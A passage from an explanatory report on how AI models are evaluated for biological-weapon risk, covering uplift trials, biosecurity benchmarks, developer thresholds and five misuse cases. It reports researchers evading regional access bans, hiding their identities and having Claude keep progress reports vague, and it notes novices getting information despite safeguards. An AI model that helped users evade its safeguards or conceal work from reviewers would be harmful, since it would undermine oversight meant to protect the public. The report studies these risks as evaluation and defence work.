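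In one set of requests, the Commission asked companies about their models' safety and security, independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The Commission didn't name the companies in the first set, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models.

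It's unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding and says that ignoring one can lead to a fine. But Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under other parts of the Act, a company can decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Hardwareluxx reported that the legal form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic wasn't public.

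No public account mentions a question about biological weapons. A full answer to the question about independent testing would still reveal whether anyone outside the company had tested a model for biological risk, and perhaps what they found. Developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing large-scale risks. If those answers were poor, the AI Office could then test the models itself under Article 92.

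Hacking had dominated the EU's dealings with developers throughout the year. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks were in the headlines. About 35 people supervise the most powerful models, so each investigation of a hacking incident leaves fewer staff to organise biological tests.

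## What tests built on open knowledge have settled and what they leave open

How much a test misses when it is built on published science depends on the attacker the testers have in mind. A beginner copying a known weapon needs help with ordinary laboratory work, and thousands of scientists without clearances can judge that help. But an expert team designing a new weapon may need help that very few people are qualified to judge, some of whom are bound by secrecy.

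### Novices in the laboratory

The best public evidence about beginners comes from the eight-week trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal but no instructions, and they chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

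| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The researchers chose the first row in advance as their main result. It gives no sign that AI helped, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

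The trial was inconclusive because the tasks were much harder than planned or predicted. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

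The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a beginner 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is probably the most useful figure for a government, because it suggests that mid-2025 models were unlikely to triple a beginner's chances on a task like these. But the researchers turned to this analysis after the planned one had proved too weak, so it deserves less trust than one they had committed to in advance. The same model put the uplift for the whole core sequence at only 1.3, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for each step of an attack, as the simple four-step illustration might suggest.

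People with AI got further, even when they didn't finish. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. With more than eight weeks, some might have used that head start to finish, while others might just have got stuck at the hardest stages earlier.

The AI group also didn't use all the help the models could give. Two in five of its members never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

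A real attacker could find the work harder or easier than these volunteers did. The volunteers didn't have to find premises, equipment or suppliers, and some of their tasks were simpler than an attacker's would be. But they worked alone for four hours a day and had only four hours of training in how to use AI.

The models used in the trial are now old. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the final week. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with a 2026 model. Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview that year, but they concerned virology protocols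 and catastrophic scenarios.

Classified knowledge would have made little difference to the outcome of the laboratory trial, because instruments measured the results and old files could not have added successes that did not occur. It might have changed the choice of tasks, though the advisers Hong and colleagues consulted already included national security experts.

### Novices on written tests

The models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal on written and computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) reports a trial in which novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts took four of the eight tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those four. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

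The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the information the models could provide. About nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

The two trials used many of the same models, so newer AI can't explain why uplift was about 4 on paper but perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory. Tacit knowledge is one likely reason. Another is that specialists write the test questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or notice when the model's answer is wrong.

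One of the eight tests was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. It has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Each question lists several statements, and a person or model has to pick out every true one and no false ones. Even experts score low under this rule, because someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a question with six statements right only 26% of the time. Experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions without images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model called Beam.

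Zhang and colleagues note that by 2025 the leading model had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialities. In November 2026, Beam's developers ranked Beam among the highest-scoring models. A high score was alarming when few models could match a specialist, but it is now little help in telling which of the strongest models is the most dangerous.

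The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test comes a little closer to such material by focusing on organisms that biosecurity experts chose because they might be used as weapons. AI raised novices' scores on it about fourfold. Intelligence on what attackers have tried to obtain could improve the choice of organisms, but marking the answers would still require only an ordinary virologist.

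### What open tests leave out on purpose

Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge risks publishing the knowledge too. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) by testing related knowledge instead. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that a person would need before learning the dangerous material, knowledge close to that material, or separate pieces of it.

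The researchers asked specialists to flag any question that seemed sensitive, and removed every flagged question. Two more specialists then checked each remaining question in biology and chemistry, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls. The researchers also left out some areas of biology entirely, because they thought even listing them publicly would be unwise. The benchmark therefore has gaps where the danger is greatest, and readers can't tell exactly what is missing.

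Li and colleagues expected a low score on the benchmark to be stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous, because a model that knows the facts may still be unable to combine them into a workable plan. To check whether the public questions were a fair substitute for the 122 sensitive biology questions they had kept private, they gave both sets to two small models. Each model did about equally well on both. They then used unlearning, a technique that alters a model so that it loses knowledge of a subject. One model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its score on the private questions fell by a similar amount.

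This is encouraging but limited evidence. With only 122 questions, chance could shift a score of 65% by about 8 points either way, so scores that look about equal could really differ. Unlearning also damaged the models' knowledge of basic virology, so the private scores may have fallen because the models had lost knowledge of the whole subject, rather than because the two sets of questions are closely linked. Both models also date from 2023.

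A test built on open knowledge can substitute for a test of sensitive knowledge only if a model tends to learn the sensitive material along with the ordinary material around it. If a company removes the most dangerous papers from a model's training data but keeps the textbooks, the model may do well on the open test and badly on the sensitive one, so the open test would overstate the danger. A broad test could also understate the danger of a specialised model that has deep knowledge of one sensitive area the test barely covers.

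The questions also have to stay difficult enough to distinguish models that know more of the sensitive material from those that know less. Two models could both score 95% on the substitute even though one would answer 40% of the sensitive questions correctly and the other 80%.

Whoever writes the substitute must also know what it stands in for. Uncleared specialists wrote the 122 withheld questions, so those questions were sensitive but not classified. Testers can include questions like these by keeping the test private, as the European Commission plans to do, but they would still miss any question that only someone with classified knowledge would think to ask. Cleared testers could measure how much this matters by repeating Li and colleagues' comparison with a classified set of questions and a wide range of current models. If scores on the open and classified sets rose and fell together,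 the open questions would be good enough for most purposes.

### Expert teams and new weapons

AI companies set separate thresholds for helping beginners make known weapons and helping experts make new ones. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, uses the levels High and Critical.

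| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help with making or obtaining, and using, a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing a new weapon without one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit |
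| OpenAI's High | People with basic relevant training | Meaningful help with creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI's Critical | An expert, or the model working without people | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process of making a biological one |

OpenAI first applied the High level to biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the test results of a later model, specialised in biology, met the High threshold but not the Critical one.

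In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that the model passes CB-1, its lower threshold, but treats it as if it does. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could save even specialists substantial time. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 the same way, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Both companies already apply safeguards as if their models could help a novice make a known weapon, so classified evidence about that risk is less useful. Evidence that the danger was real would support a decision they have already made. Classified evidence could change their behaviour only by showing that a particular safeguard was too weak, or that the danger was small enough to relax the safeguards.

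Whether models have reached the upper threshold, CB-2, is still in doubt. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Without safeguards, the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. In a few areas, it might already replace a world-class expert. Anthropic decided it fell short overall because it was weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

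The company therefore released the general version, Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict its use for advanced biology, and planned to give vetted researchers access to the full abilities. It also acknowledged that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model if it tried hard, for example by stealing it. The classifiers on the public version would not stop that state from using the unprotected model.

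### What the CB-2 judgement rests on

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in several ways. Panels of specialists from inside and outside the company questioned it about every stage of developing a weapon and scored its help. Five teams, each with a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled AI user, worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. In a chemical trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Six biologists, paired with AI specialists, spent 16 hours on a harmless problem to see whether they could match world-leading scientists. Outside specialists graded the results. Most of these tests used a version of the model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests.

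Two automated tests covered skills relevant to new weapons, and in one Anthropic compared the model with 57 people who were among the best in the US at combining biology and machine learning. Anthropic seems to have given these tests less weight than the experts' opinions, at least by September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, notes that the newer model passed the formal CB-2 tests but that Anthropic did not consider this enough to show it had crossed the threshold. It criticises the evaluations for drifting towards "vibe checks" because models keep passing the formal ones.

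That may be unfair to the company, since a formal test that a harmless model can pass is useless as a threshold. But the conclusion then depends heavily on a few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, estimates that the expert exercises may have involved fewer than ten specialists, with only three judging chemical weapons.

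Trials this small can miss large effects. Suppose graders had marked each plan in the chemical trial as pass or fail, and five of the seven chemists with AI had passed and none of the three without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 8% of the time, which is too often to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

In describing its methods for testing Mythos 5, Anthropic identifies the testers by their scientific background or operational experience and doesn't mention security clearances. Some of the testers may have worked for governments.

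Secret knowledge could matter more for CB-2 than for any of the novice results. The threshold assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons. Intelligence about past and present programmes could show whether that is true, and which experts their managers found hardest to replace. Anthropic also has to compare its model with a world-leading specialist, but secrecy rules may stop that specialist from taking part where the weapons work has no peaceful use.

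Yet the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below the threshold were general ones. Any experienced scientist can notice that a model has few original ideas or can't recover from a serious mistake. The chemical specialists also found arithmetic errors, inconsistent estimates and overly optimistic plans. None of these findings required classified files. If a weapon is really new, no archive contains the right answer. Old records could help testers judge the later stages of the work, which a new weapon may share with old ones, but they would be a poor guide to whether the central idea would succeed.

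### Five cases of worrying research

The teams that a CB-2 model would help already have trained scientists and laboratories, and some people in that position are using today's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. None of the cases involved the company's most capable models, and all the users had bypassed its ban on access from certain regions.

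| Work done with Claude | Clues besides the science |
|---|---|
| A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Civilian researchers planned the work, but it was to take place at a military institute |
| Several weeks of planning research on a virus with pandemic potential | The institution looked credible, but the researcher hid their location and identity |
| A complete grant application for research on dangerous viruses, drafted in about an hour | The laboratory had links to a state, and the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
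| A catalogue of natural toxins and a tool for improving on them, with a medical aim | The project had state support in a place that international assessments had already raised concerns about |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports |

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company can't say any of these scientists intended harm. All five projects could have had legitimate uses, such as vaccines, medicines or early warning of an epidemic.

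A good biologist could judge much of the danger without classified information. Anthropic could see that the first two projects might produce a more dangerous virus. Its classifiers blocked the first application and, in the second case, limited the researcher to the company's weakest models. Anthropic thinks those models gave mostly clerical help, but no outsider has checked.

Anthropic's classifiers did little to hinder the other three projects. The company had built them to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were trained researchers studying something else. Stricter filters would have blocked a good deal of medical research too. Anthropic concluded that it also needs to know who its users are and where they work, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to people it has vetted.

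Intent is much harder to judge from the science. Everyone who uses Claude from a banned region has to hide their location, including people doing ordinary research, so hiding it is weak evidence of bad intent. Vague progress reports are a better clue, though a scientist might write them to protect a commercial idea. If 1 in 100 such projects belonged to a weapons programme, and those projects were six times as likely as the others to have vague reports, a vague report would raise the chance that a project belonged to one from 1% to about 6%. If an intelligence agency already had reason to put the chance at 50% for the institute involved, the same report on identical biology would raise it to 86%.

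Researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that most scientists in the Soviet programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An interview with such a scientist, or a complete record of their conversations with a chatbot, could look entirely innocent. Finding out the real purpose would take information about the people who direct and fund the institute, which intelligence agencies normally gather.

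Anthropic did use some information of this kind, but from public sources. In the fourth case it relied partly on published assessments of whether countries were meeting their treaty obligations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment as evidence that such people exist. Governments can evidently publish some of what they know in a form developers can use, though a yearly summary won't identify a particular laboratory.

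Companies also have evidence that intelligence agencies lack. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. An agency could compare such a list with its own files and might recognise a name that the company did not. Anthropic says it shared findings from the first case with governments and other AI developers. Even so, the operator had regained access within days and was sending other companies' models requests that Claude would refuse.

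### Would secrets or better trials add more?

The case for using classified knowledge in testing is strongest when the attacker is a state or an expert team. Once a model outscores most specialists, open tests have little left to measure, and the remaining questions concern abilities that few civilians have ever needed. Misjudging the risk from an expert team could also do more harm than misjudging the risk from a beginner, because the team is far more likely to succeed. Classified intelligence can also help determine whether anyone with the necessary laboratory is trying to build a biological weapon, which no test of a model addresses.

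The case for better trials applies to both beginners and experts. The biggest uncertainty about beginners arises because only nine of 153 people succeeded and no similar trial has used a current model. UK AISI's novice studies might help, but it has published too little about them to settle the matter. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Security clearances would not reduce the cost of such a trial. If each person worked the same hours as Hong's participants for an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would total about $2.5 million, a quarter of CAISI's annual budget.

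The most obvious improvement for expert teams is also to involve more people. Suppose specialists rate a model's help on a five-point scale, and each rating typically differs from the average specialist's view by one point. Because of this disagreement alone, the average rating from a panel of three would typically be off by about 0.6 points, and from a panel of thirty by about 0.2. Most of those thirty would not need a clearance, so developers could recruit them now.

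Even a panel of thirty could share a mistake that only cleared specialists would catch. Those specialists would be most useful on a panel that already had enough practising scientists for testers to tell a real difference in knowledge from ordinary disagreement between a few individuals.
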